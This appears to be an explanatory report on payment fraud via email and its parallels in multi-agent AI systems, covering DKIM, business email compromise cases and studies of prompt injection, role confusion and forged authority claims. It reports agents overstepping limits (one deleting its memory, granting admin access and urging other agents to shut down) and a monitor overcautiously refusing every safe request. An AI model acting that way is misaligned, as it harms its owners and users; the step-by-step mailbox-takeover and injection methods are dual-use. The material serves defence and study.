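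DKIM2 would not solve the first failure, in which a trusted company signs text that a stranger wrote. Clayton and colleagues say that signers who care about their reputation will want to avoid signing malicious content, but that it can be difficult to recognize in a single message. They also state that passing a DKIM2 check does not show that a message is of value to the recipient or that the changes a forwarder has declared are benign.

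The design of DKIM2 is still changing. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2025) posted a first specification under their own names in August 2025, and an IETF working group has since taken it over. The version of November 1, 2026, is a working draft. A companion good-practice guide from the IETF (2026) marks several questions as unresolved, including what should become of DMARC. PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained* found no support for DKIM2 among major mailbox providers as of August 2026. For now, a company that receives a validly signed message has to consider that the signer may have sent it to somebody else.

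### Replayed messages and quoted ones

Pressing the Forward button in a mail program is different from forwarding by a mail server. When an employee presses it, the program usually creates a new message from the employee's address and copies the old text into it. The employee's company signs the new message. The old signature can't authenticate the copied text because it covered different headers and a different body, and the program normally omits it.

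Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing manager sends the accounts clerk a message with a forwarded note below it: "The new account is correct, please use it from now on. Ines Norvik." The clerk's software can verify that the message came from manufacturer.example, and the clerk may be quite sure that the purchasing manager sent it, but neither fact is evidence that Ines wrote the note. The purchasing manager could have invented it or left out a line limiting her approval to one small invoice. He could also have honestly copied a message from the look-alike domain. In Lampson and colleagues' notation, the note comes from "purchasing manager | Ines", meaning the purchasing manager quoting Ines. An approval that a software agent copies into its own message has the same form.

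The signature on a replayed message still shows which domain signed those exact words, but not whether the signer meant them for this recipient or still stands by them. A quoted message comes with no such evidence, so the recipient depends entirely on the honesty and care of whoever copied it. The fraudster in Microsoft's example exploited this by putting an invented conversation with the chief executive below his request for $9,860. He didn't have to forge an earlier signature, because readers don't expect one on quoted text.

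DKIM2 would not change this, because its instructions for undoing changes apply to a message that forwarders have passed along, and the Forward button creates a new message with a new chain. Clayton and colleagues also allow an intermediary to replace the existing chain with a new one if it can sign for the address in the From field. The recipient can then verify only what has happened since the new chain began.

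The purchasing manager could instead attach Ines's original email as a complete file, with its headers. If Norvik still publishes the same key and nothing has altered the signed parts, software can check the old signature, and the clerk no longer has to rely on the manager's copy. But like a replayed message, the attachment may be two years old, or Ines may have been writing about a different payment.

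## Business email compromise: payment orders from real and imitated accounts

Business email compromise is fraud in which a criminal uses a real or imitated business account to obtain a payment or data. The criminal may imitate an executive or supplier of the victim's company, or take over a real account and write from it. A check that catches imitated accounts may miss a message sent from a stolen one.

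### An imitated president and an imitated supplier

In September 2014, Alicia Evans, who processed travel expenses at the software company Medidata, received a message showing the name, email address and photograph of the company's president. It said that Medidata was close to completing a confidential acquisition and that a lawyer named Michael Meyer would contact her. Meyer called the same day, asked for a wire transfer and said there was no time for a check. Evans told him she needed an email from the president and approval from two senior colleagues. All three then received an email, apparently from the president, asking them to make the payment. Evans entered the account details Meyer had given her, her colleagues approved the transfer, and Medidata wired $4,770,226.

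According to *Medidata Solutions, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Co.* (2017), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, the thief put his own address in the email's envelope and the address of Medidata's president in the From field. Gmail, which handled Medidata's mail, matched the From address to the president and added the president's name and picture. An enforced DMARC policy could have kept this message out of the inbox.

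Two days later, Meyer asked for a second transfer. One of the approvers, Ho Chin, thought the address in the Reply-To field looked suspicious. Evans wrote a new email to the president, who replied that he had not requested either payment.

In 2013, criminals defrauded Apache, a Texas oil producer, by imitating Petrofac, one of its contractors. A caller told an Apache employee in Scotland that Petrofac had new bank details, and the employee asked for a formal request on Petrofac's letterhead. A week later, Apache received an email from petrofacltd.com (the real domain was petrofac.com) with a signed letter attached. An employee called the number on the letterhead and concluded that the request was genuine, and a second employee approved the change. Apache then paid about $7 million of real Petrofac invoices into the criminals' account. Within a month, it learned that Petrofac had not received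 the money. By its own account, Apache lost about $2.4 million after recoveries.

Both companies claimed on their insurance, and both insurers pointed out that employees had authorized the payments. The New York court ruled for Medidata because the thief had tricked the employees into consenting. In *Apache Corporation v. Great American Insurance Company* (2016), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled against Apache, finding that the email was "merely incidental" to an authorized transfer. The policies and state laws differed, but in both cases employees with the authority to make payments had relied on an order from someone who had no right to give it.

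### A thief in the supplier's mailbox

Criminals frequently gain access to real accounts by deceiving the owner or breaking into a computer, according to the FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024). In the 48,000-euro example, a takeover of Ines Norvik's account might go like this:

1. The thief obtains her password, perhaps with a false sign-in page like the one behind the forged Google subpoena.
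2. He reads her mail for some weeks without sending anything. He finds the invoice for 48,000 euros, its due date, the name of the manufacturer's clerk and plenty of examples of how Ines writes.
3. He sets a mail rule that moves the clerk's messages to a folder Ines never opens.
4. A week before the payment is due, he replies in the existing thread and asks the clerk to use a new account.
5. The clerk writes back to ask whether the change is correct, and the thief says it is.

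The manufacturer's server might record these headers for his reply:

```
Return-Path: <ines@norvik-castings.example>
Authentication-Results: mx.manufacturer.example;
    spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=norvik-castings.example;
    dkim=pass header.d=norvik-castings.example;
    dmarc=pass header.from=norvik-castings.example
From: "Ines Norvik" <ines@norvik-castings.example>
Subject: Re: Invoice 2217
```

Every result is correct, because the message came from Norvik's server. A program that compares the address with the one in the manufacturer's records will find a match, and the clerk can scroll down to earlier messages that Ines really wrote. DKIM2 would not help either, because the message went straight from Norvik to the manufacturer.

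The request is also current and meant for this manufacturer. It is false only in that Ines did not write it and Norvik does not want its money sent there. Better domain authentication can't reveal either fact, so the manufacturer has to check them some other way.

### The FBI's figures for 2025

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims of online crime. In 2025, it received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, with losses of about $3.05 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The average loss was about $123,000, roughly six times the average for all IC3 complaints. Only investment fraud cost victims more in total, at $8.6 billion. (The figure of 21,442 complaints that some summaries give for 2025 is the 2024 count.)

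Losses fell from 2023 to 2024, then rose 10 percent in 2025, to about 3 percent above the 2023 total.

These figures cover only what victims reported, and CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that an unknown number of victims never file a report. Some victims may file more than once, although the FBI tries to remove duplicate losses. The FBI also assigns each complaint a single crime type, so a mailbox theft that led to a false invoice could be counted under another heading. The tables don't separate imitated accounts from stolen ones.

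The FBI's 2024 notice put worldwide "exposed" losses from October 2013 to December 2023 at $55.5 billion, based on complaints, police reports and filings from financial institutions. The complaints alone came to about $21.7 billion, which gives some idea of how much they leave out.

Only 135 of the complaints from 2025 mentioned artificial intelligence, with losses of about $30 million, or 1 percent of the total. This is probably an undercount, because a clerk who receives a well-written email about bank details can't tell whether a language model wrote it.

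### Call-back to a number already on file

Companies use several controls that don't depend on the email itself. They answer different questions from the list of five:

| Control | What happens | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back | The clerk telephones the supplier on a number held before the request arrived. | Who wrote the request and whether it is current. It also establishes authority if the person reached is entitled to make the change. |
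| Two-person approval | A second employee has to release the payment. | Whether the manufacturer's staff may pay. It establishes facts about the supplier only if the second employee checks them separately. |
| Waiting period | The manufacturer pays nothing into a new account for a set number of days. | Nothing by itself, but it gives people time to answer the other questions. |
| Payee-name check | A bank compares the payee's name with the name on the receiving account. | Who owns the bank account, but not who sent the request. |

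Of these, only call-back can settle the main question in a takeover, because the clerk can ask Ines directly. It also lets a genuine request go through. If Norvik really has changed banks, Ines can say so, and the manufacturer pays on time.

Apache called to verify the change, but it used a number that the criminals had supplied, so the call reached them. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit thought that a properly directed call would "doubtless" have prevented the loss, and suggested using contact details from past dealings with the supplier. This opinion about one case is not evidence of how often call-backs work, but the reasoning is sound because the real Petrofac would have had no reason to confirm a change it had not requested.

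A 2026 case supports the same practice. A caller who had altered his caller ID impersonated a company's overseas chief executive and ordered an emergency transfer of HK$14.5 million. The fraud was discovered when the bank asked the parent company about the transaction, according to The Standard's *Police arrest 61 in citywide crackdown as phone scams surge* (2026). Hong Kong police advise anyone in doubt to hang up and call back on a known official number. Calling back helps because a false caller ID does not redirect an outgoing call.

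Checking by email is weaker because a thief who controls the mailbox can answer the message himself. Evans's new message exposed the Medidata fraud because the thief had imitated the president's address but did not control his mailbox.

A thief can sometimes take over the telephone number too, by persuading a mobile operator to move it to a telephone he controls. This is called a SIM swap. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million from fraud of all kinds. The thief could also write to say that Norvik has a new telephone number, wait for the clerk to update the file, and send the new bank details a month later. A company that relies on call-back therefore needs to check changes to contact details as carefully as changes to bank accounts.

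### Two approvers who read the same email

Medidata's first transfer needed three people. Evans entered the payment, and Chin and a colleague approved it. The thief deceived all three with one group email that appeared to come from the company's president. Chin and his colleague had no separate evidence that the president wanted the payment, so their approval confirmed only that Evans had followed the instructions.

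A second approver helps most by checking something the first did not. Suppose each approver misses one forgery in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25 (1/5 × 1/5). But if they rely on the same forged email, the second will tend to repeat the first's mistakes, and both may still miss nearly one in five.

The second transfer shows that the control can work. Chin questioned the Reply-To address after Evans had entered the transfer and one colleague had approved it. But the company had already lost $4.8 million, and the rule requiring Chin's approval did not require him to check that address. The second employee at Apache also approved a forged request, after a colleague's call had apparently confirmed it.

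In the 48,000-euro case, the manufacturer could have the second approver call back on a number from the signed contract. The approver would then have evidence independent of the clerk's summary.

### Waiting periods and payee names

Apache began paying into the false account about a week after it changed the bank details, and the fraud came to light because Petrofac had not received its money. Waiting another week would not have revealed the fraud, because Petrofac had no reason to complain until a payment was late. A waiting period is more useful if the company also tells the supplier about the change, using the contact details it had before the change. The notice shouldn't go only by email, since a thief with access to the supplier's mailbox could delete it.

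Evidence that delay helps comes mainly from banks. In April 2025, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI had asked for a freeze on the same account in March, after an earlier fraud, so the receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the payment instructions. The instructions turned out to be false, and the sending bank recalled the money. The case supports holding a payment while somebody checks it, but the banks had an unusually good reason to be suspicious.

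The FBI team that arranges such freezes handled 3,900 cases of many kinds of fraud in 2025. It froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to take, or 58 percent. That rate may not hold for a typical victim, because the cases involved only a small part of the $17.7 billion lost to online fraud that year. Both FBI documents advise victims to contact their bank immediately. Waiting before paying costs less than trying to recover the money afterwards, although a supplier that really has closed its old account may be paid late.

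A payee-name check could catch a different mistake by warning the clerk when the name on the payment order doesn't match the name on the account. Without the check, the manufacturer might type "Norvik Castings" beside somebody else's account number, and the bank would send the money to that account.

A name check might have helped in the earlier fraud involving the account in the Oregon case. A home buyer in Missouri had received wire instructions, apparently from a title company, for more than $1.3 million. The receiving account belonged to a victim of another scam, who had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The check might have shown that the title company did not own the account.

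The evidence for name checks here is indirect, and a thief can prepare for them. He might register a company with a name close to Norvik's or claim that a separate finance company now collects Norvik's payments. The account name would then match what the clerk typed. Even an account that belongs to Norvik could be the wrong one, for example if a dishonest employee there controls it.

### Urgency, secrecy and the Arup video call

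Criminals often give the victim a reason not to use these controls, as the thief who targeted Medidata did by insisting on secrecy and speed. Neither demand would have seemed strange to Evans, because Medidata had recently told its finance staff about a possible acquisition and asked them to be ready for urgent transactions.

The fraud on Arup, a London-based engineering firm, added a fake video meeting. In mid-January 2024, an employee in the finance department of its Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and said the company had to carry out a secret transaction, the South China Morning Post reported. The employee joined a video conference with what seemed to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. As instructed, he made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about US$26 million, to five bank accounts over about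 a week.

Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. Police said the criminals had found video and audio of the executives on YouTube and used it to imitate them. The deepfakes were prerecorded and did not interact with the employee, according to TRT World's *Deepfake impersonators scam multinational firm into paying millions*. Tech Monitor reported that a police superintendent thought the apparent presence of several colleagues had put subtle peer pressure on the employee.

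The employee discovered the fraud after about a week by contacting headquarters. According to Business Insider, police received a report on January 29 and had still made no arrests when Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. Arup said that its finances and operations were unaffected and that the criminals had not compromised its internal systems, Dezeen reported. The criminals could steal the money without access to those systems because an employee who could make payments was following their orders.

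The same people arranged the first message and the video call that seemed to confirm it, so the call was equivalent to Apache's call to the number on the letterhead. An unexpected question might have exposed the recordings, which could not respond, but a company shouldn't rely on this test because a criminal who can imitate a voice live could answer. Calling the chief financial officer's usual number would have been a better test, because cloning a person's voice doesn't redirect calls to their number.

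Calling to confirm a payment order is hardest when the order seems to come from the top of the company and forbids discussion, because a junior employee may reasonably fear offending a real executive. Companies can make the call easier by requiring it for every new account, however urgent the payment, and by not letting any executive waive it in a message.

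## How a message from another agent reaches a language model

A clerk who doubts a request can telephone the supplier before paying, but a payment agent may have only the text of the request. Suppose Norvik Castings' agent sends the request to move the 48,000 euros. The manufacturer's server can check the request against the key already on file, but the language model that interprets the request does not receive the key.

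### From a verified key to a line of text

The request passes through five steps:

1. **The sending agent authenticates.** Norvik's agent proves that it holds Norvik's private key. The companies might use mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates, or sign each request. Agents that use Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for messages between agents, can also publish a signed description of themselves, known as an Agent Card.
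2. **The receiving server verifies the proof.** It compares the key with its records and concludes that the request came from Norvik's system and that nobody altered it on the way.
3. **The application handles the result.** It may keep the verified identity in a variable that the model cannot change, drop it, or rewrite it as text, such as "Message from Norvik Castings". A careless developer may take the name from a field that the sender filled in.
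4. **A template fills the context window.** It adds the new request to the instructions and other text there. Special markers show where each part begins and what role it has, such as a user's request or the output of a tool.
5. **The model produces its next output.** It has no separate record of who sent each passage, so it has to infer this from the markers, the wording and the position of the text.

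*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) warns that skipping the proof lets attackers pose as trusted agents. But even a perfect proof stops constraining the model at the third step. A model assigns a probability to each possible output y given its token sequence x, written P(y | x). The server's result, "verified" or "not verified", is not a separate term in this formula. If the application produces the same x for a verified message and an unverified one, the model therefore assigns the same output probabilities to both.

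The application can write v into x as words, which gives the model some evidence about the sender. But a sender can write similar words, and the model may give them the same weight. Only ordinary code can use v itself, for example to discard an unverified message before the model reads it.

Norvik's signature doesn't cover the token sequence either, because Norvik signed its own message and the manufacturer's software then composed a longer text around it. Forwarding an email has the same effect.

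Proof of who sent a message also doesn't show that its claims are true, and no template could change that. *PCM* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to attach evidence to their claims, notes that mutual TLS, signed Agent Cards and signed web requests all prove who sent a message, but "the sender is the very party whose claims are in doubt".

A system can carry evidence of authority separately from evidence of identity, but then the recipient has to know who could have produced the evidence of authority. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, built a prototype in which four parties handle a fictional healthcare reimbursement. Each agent signed its own requests, and a separate record showed the authority that came from an earlier party. An HMAC, a checksum computed with a shared secret key, protected this record. The checksum proved only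 that someone with the key had produced the record, so an intermediary that held the key could change the authority in it and compute a new checksum that verified.

Four kinds of false request can therefore reach the manufacturer's model after a correct key check:

| What the model reads | What the key check proves | What is false | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name or title that the sender chose | Which registered system sent the message | The name or title | Display name in an email |
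| A passage that imitates an instruction from the manufacturer's own staff | Norvik's system sent the whole message | Who is giving the instruction | Control tones from a caller |
| A statement that a manager has approved the new account | Norvik's system sent the statement | The manager's approval | Note copied into a forwarded email |
| An account number that a stranger gave to Norvik's agent | Norvik's system sent the number | Whose account it is | Message from a stolen mailbox |

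### A name that the sender chose

Suppose the manufacturer's payment agent can ask several other agents for help, each labeled with a name and a short description. An attacker who controls a label may be able to influence which agent gets the work.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with orchestrators, models that divide a job among other agents, or subagents. The orchestrator could not change files itself, so it had to choose from four subagents. The researchers gave one of them a private risky goal, such as following a malicious instruction hidden in a file, while the other three worked for the user. The orchestrator saw a true label for each subagent, a false one or none. A label could show the subagent's model, its tier (frontier or cheaper) or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's model family.

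Mao and colleagues ran the benchmark's 1,890 tasks with eight orchestrators, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, and three harnesses, the software that connects models to tools and to one another. Not every orchestrator ran in every harness, so they tested 16 combinations, which produced 27,826 valid runs.

In the OpenCode harness, orchestrators that saw true family labels obtained the risky response in 25.9 percent of tasks. Reversing the labels raised this to 74.6 percent. The risky response determined what the system did in 18.1 percent of tasks with true labels and 25.3 percent with reversed ones, so the labels apparently had more influence on whom the orchestrator asked than on whose advice the system followed.

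Some of the difference may come from the models rather than the labels. In the examples Mao and colleagues print, the set of models behind the labels changes along with the label. Each scenario has 63 tasks, which is the number of combinations of seven kinds of label, three risky goals and three rules about how many subagents to consult. That leaves no tasks for varying the set of models independently.

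The study's best-known figure is that when another subagent contradicted the risky one, orchestrators took the risky subagent's advice or left it in charge in 72.0 percent of runs on average, with a range of 48 to 100 percent across the 16 combinations. This doesn't mean most tasks ended badly. When orchestrators could choose how many subagents to consult, 73.2 percent of tasks in OpenCode produced no contradicting evidence. Kimi-K2.6 stayed with the contradicted subagent every time, yet it had the second-lowest harm score of the eight orchestrators in OpenCode. A language model did the scoring, although its agreement with human experts on a sample of 96 runs was fairly good (a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

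Some runs went well. With true labels, MiniMax-M3 refused to run a poisoned add-on. After the researchers swapped two labels, the risky subagent received work on the same task, but a second subagent found the hidden instruction and a third removed it. Such corrections worked better when they came early. When all four subagents had replied and one contradicted another, the risk spread in 13.4 percent of tasks if the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5 percent if it changed course afterwards.

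Mao and colleagues also tried proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine. This raised the harm score in all three harnesses, from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode, from 20.6 to 23.4 in Pi and by a negligible 0.2 points in OpenClaw. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, mostly of how well the orchestrator supervised its subagents, but also slightly raised the harm score in OpenCode and Pi. They tested these remedies only with MiniMax-M3, so the numbers may not hold for other models. Proof of identity would plausibly do little good here because the risky subagent really was the model on its label. A green check beside a telephone call has the same weakness if people take it to mean that the caller is honest.

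*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes a closer parallel to a false display name, although the impostor was a person rather than another agent. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave on a private server on the chat service Discord. One agent, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and had an owner named Chris. A researcher changed his display name to "Chris" and asked Ash for things only its owner should get.

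Ash refused in the channel where they had already been talking, because it noticed that the researcher's Discord ID, which stays the same when an account's name changes, did not match Chris's. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation. Ash accepted him as Chris, prepared to shut down, deleted the contents of its memory and configuration files, and gave him administrative access.

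Discord could distinguish the two accounts throughout. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's permanent instructions, so that the agent can check a sender's ID against it in every channel. A mail program does much the same when it compares the domain in a From address with the one on file. This was one incident with one agent, so it shows that the deception can work but not how often.

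### Text that sounds like the user

A sender can also claim false authority in the body of a message. Norvik's agent might send an ordinary invoice that contains a passage written like an instruction from the manufacturer's finance staff. The server correctly attributes every word to Norvik, and the template places the whole message between markers that label it as outside data. The model may still treat the passage as an instruction from its own user.

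Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the cause inside models. They placed identical passages of ordinary web text between the markers for each of five roles, including user, tool and the model's own reasoning. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to tell the roles apart. Because the words were the same in every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

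Next, they placed users' messages from 200 real conversations between the markers for tool output and applied the probe to them. In four open models, the probe gave an average probability of 76 to 88 percent that the text came from a user, and never more than 20 percent that it came from a tool. This suggests that the markers did not determine how the models represented the text.

A telephone caller could produce the network's actual control tone, but the developer's software inserts the role markers and can keep outsiders from supplying real ones. The sender can then only imitate the style of a role. However, the models represented style and markers internally in much the same way, so the imitation could have a similar effect to a real marker.

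In one experiment, a web page contained a fake user command to send a secret file to a stranger. Five of the six models tested obeyed in 0 to 2 percent of attempts, and the sixth, gpt-oss-20b, in 26 percent. The rates rose to between 56 and 70 percent when the researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning. In a related test with harmful questions, rewriting the imitated reasoning in a neutral style cut its success rate from 61 to 10 percent, even though the argument stayed the same.

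Ye and colleagues then placed one command in 212 settings, some of which stated that the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group scored by the probe as least like user text and 70 percent of the time in the group scored as most like it. They conclude that models resist familiar attacks mainly by recognizing them, without reliably tracking where text came from. The correlation supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it, and they probed only open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

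Placement still has some effect on behavior. In 192 sessions that *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes, models followed instructions in the tool layer less often than others, 26 percent of the time against 55. The content of an instruction mattered about four times as much as its position. (Developers also train models to rank instructions by source.)

### An approval from a manager, passed on by an agent

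Norvik's agent might write that the manufacturer's purchasing manager has approved the new account. This is a quotation, like the note from Ines Norvik in the purchasing manager's forwarded email, and the sender's signature cannot confirm it. A clerk could at least see that the manager had copied the note. But an agent may summarize a message before another model reads it, and the summary can remove the signs that someone was only quoting.

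Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured the effect on monitors, which are models that approve or refuse other agents' actions. He wrote 40 requests that would be acceptable with real authorization and risky without it, such as giving a contractor access to a company's data. Each came with one of four notes. The note made no claim of authorization, claimed it but marked the claim as unverified, made the claim with no mark, or marked it as verified. The table gives the approval rates, in percent, for six of the 11 monitors:

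| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | No mark | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 5.2 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 8.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 48.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Llama, Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek nearly always refused when the note marked the claim of authorization as unverified, as they should have. Without that mark, they approved about as often as if somebody had verified the claim. Qwen2.5-3B did worse. It approved almost everything when somebody mentioned authorization, even with an explicit warning that the claim was unverified, and refused almost everything otherwise.

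The mark can be lost without an attacker. In Hu's tests, five models that shorten notes for an agent's memory lost the meaning of the warning in 36 to 90 percent of cases. Models that wrote summaries lost it in 10 to 13 percent. When he connected a summarizer, a memory model and a monitor, the approval rate for risky requests rose from 0–5 percent to 57–81 percent, depending on the monitor.

With the warning intact, the three monitors in that test also refused 47 to 100 percent of safe requests, with Qwen2.5-14B refusing all of them. It had become cautious about every request and did not distinguish the ones that lacked approval. A manufacturer using it would have blocked the false request for 48,000 euros, but also its suppliers' genuine requests.

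Preserving the words of the warning helped only partly. When Hu switched to a summarizer that kept the warning's words 98 percent of the time, the monitors still approved 43 to 48 percent of risky requests. Most of the monitors had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, showed the largest change when the mark disappeared.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points out that asking for the manager's approval in the agents' own conversation would not solve the problem, because anyone who can write there can answer.

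### A supplier's agent that somebody has misled

In the case most like a stolen mailbox, Norvik's own agent sends the false account number. A stranger emailed the number to Norvik that morning, and the agent copied it into the next payment request. The message has the correct name and key, and its text doesn't imitate anyone. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a compromised agent passes on bad instructions through its normal interface and the attacker never needs access to the channel between agents.

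In one example from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash stored a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document. He later added "holidays" on which agents were to behave in certain ways. Ash followed these rules, tried to get other agents to shut down, and removed people from the server.

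Ash also sent the link to other agents and explained the document to them, although nobody had told it to. The real Ash sent the material from its usual account, so checking the account ID would not have helped them. Sending a link is weaker evidence of danger than the recipients obeying the document would be, because an agent can read a document and ignore it.

Agents sometimes notice when a peer has been too trusting. In another case from the same study, one agent warned that a second agent's compliance with a researcher looked like social engineering (manipulating a person or agent to gain access). The two then agreed on a safety policy. An agent that has not read the misleading material can be a useful check, just as a second approver with independent evidence can.

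Calling back is a weaker check here than with a stolen mailbox. If the manufacturer asks Norvik's agent to confirm the new account, the question reaches the right system, but the agent may still confirm it because it is working from the same false email. The manufacturer has to ask someone who knows Norvik's bank details from another source, such as Ines.

*PCM* notes that a false claim accepted by one agent becomes a premise for every agent after it. If the payment agent writes the false account number into the supplier's record, an accounting agent may later find it and report that the payment matches the company's own data.

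### The same request from a user, a document and a peer

Several researchers have suggested that models trust other agents more than they trust people. This claim is most often based on an experiment in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. In July 2025, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested whether 18 models would run a malicious program on the computer they were using when the instructions came from a user, from hidden text in a document, or from another agent that had read the document.

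Of the 18 models, 17 ran the program at least once when the command came from the user, 15 when it came from the document and all 18 when it came from the other agent. Llama 4 refused the command from both the user and the document, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused it from the document, but all three complied when it came from an agent.

The gap is smaller than it sounds, because it amounts to one model in the first comparison and three in the second. Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded across six versions of the prompt, with up to three runs each, so a model that failed once counted the same as one that failed every time.

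The tests differed in more than the source of the command. The receiving agent's only instructions were to carry out what the calling agent sent it. It also received the command without the persuasive text used in the other tests. Lupinacci and colleagues take its compliance without that text as a sign of how readily models trust their peers. But the text may have made the other models suspicious, so its absence could explain part of the result.

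*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) isolates the effect of the label better. It tested models on 64 questions they could answer correctly on their own. For each question, the model received the same wrong answer from a "teammate", from an "unverified tool" or with no source. GPT-4o-mini changed its correct answer to a wrong one on 17, 16 and 18 questions respectively, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so on 10, 8 and 10. Without any message, each model got only one question wrong.

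The wrong answer itself caused the harm, and calling its author a teammate added little or nothing. Directly instructing the models to prioritize the evidence over the message helped only slightly, with 16 changed answers for GPT-4o-mini and seven for DeepSeek-V3.2.

This seems to conflict with Mao and colleagues' finding that labels matter a great deal, but the two experiments introduced the label at different points. The orchestrators in Mao and colleagues' experiment received the labels before choosing whom to consult, while the question-answering models received a label attached to an answer. A label may influence which messages a model receives more than how it evaluates them. The question-answering test also involved facts, and a model might respond differently to a teammate's request for a payment.

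Deference to a named source may also need separate treatment from agreement with the user. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the internal pattern associated with either a cited source or the user. In three of four open models, each removal mainly reduced the corresponding errors, those that came from trusting sources or from agreeing with the user. The result for the fourth was unclear. A developer who trains a payment agent to stop flattering its user therefore can't assume that it will also question a sentence beginning "Norvik's board has confirmed".

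### Refusals, and how much the model matters

Models often reject a plain claim of authority. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) tested four hosted assistants and Llama 3.2 with the claim that the user was their developer. Every system replied that it could not verify this.

The trouble began when the user asked the model to devise a test. The model wrote the questions, decided what counted as a good answer, graded the replies and declared the user verified. A payment agent could make the same mistake by asking a caller something that "only the head of finance would know" and then judging the answer without any record to compare it with. Even a clever question can't verify the caller unless the agent has a fact on file or a person it can reach.

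Models differ widely in how many attacks they refuse. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested 15 models on eight attacks based on the incidents in *Agents of Chaos*. Some models refused all eight, while one refused only about three (38 percent). The most expensive model refused half. Kodathala was presenting his own security product, which looks more useful if models fail, but his finding that some models refused every attack makes it look less useful.

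Newer or more expensive models are not always safer on every measure. Mao and colleagues' results include eight pairs of a frontier model and a cheaper one from the same family, run in the same harness. The frontier model had the lower harm score in all eight pairs, but in three it was more likely to stay with a subagent after another subagent had contradicted it. The rate also varied with the harness, and GPT-5.6-Luna stayed with the contradicted subagent in 75.1 percent of the relevant runs in OpenCode and 53.1 percent in Pi.

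It is harder to judge whether models are improving, because the experiments from 2025 and 2026 used different tasks and definitions of failure. The low rates that Ye and colleagues found for ordinary false commands are shares of attempts, so they can't be compared with the 83 percent of models that Lupinacci and colleagues called vulnerable to a document, which counts every model that failed at least once. Published research also focuses more on attacks than on defenses. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 3.9 times as much work on attacks.

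A good test result is therefore evidence only about the combination of model and software tested. If the manufacturer later replaces the model behind its payment agent, it has to run the tests again, even if Norvik's key, the connection and the written instructions have not changed.

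## Whether a language model can be given a separate control channel

Bell stopped callers from controlling its long-distance switches by moving the signals between them to a path that callers could not reach. In May 2024, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that language models share the old network's weakness and cannot yet have the same remedy. The argument in his essay *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, published on his website Schneier on Security, runs roughly as follows:

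1. Callers could control switches with tones because commands and voices traveled on the same path.
2. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but these measures stopped only particular tricks. The whole class of fraud ended when engineers separated the paths.
3. A language model also receives commands and data on one path.
4. Nobody can separate the two in a language model, because a model is useful only if the data it reads can change what it does.
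5. Defenses against prompt injection will therefore be piecemeal. Developers can block each attack once they know about it, but not the whole class.

Signaling System 7 separated only the commands between switches from the voice. Schneier mistakenly writes that it separated the commands between the telephone and the switch. The customer's keypad still signals in-band, over the same channel as the voice, so the network relies on a second remedy there and accepts only a short list of permitted requests. Schneier's argument leaves this remedy out.

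The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Schneier himself expected that a researcher would someday find a way to separate the paths.

Schneier was more pessimistic about existing systems in his later essays. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), he discussed a demonstration in which a shared document contained 300 words of instructions, in tiny white type, for ChatGPT to search the victim's Google Drive for API keys, which work like passwords for programs, and send them to an outside server. He concluded that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), he and Barath Raghavan wrote that models have no mechanism for marking a token's privileges, and that attackers would respond to each new boundary by copying its delimiters or claiming a higher priority.

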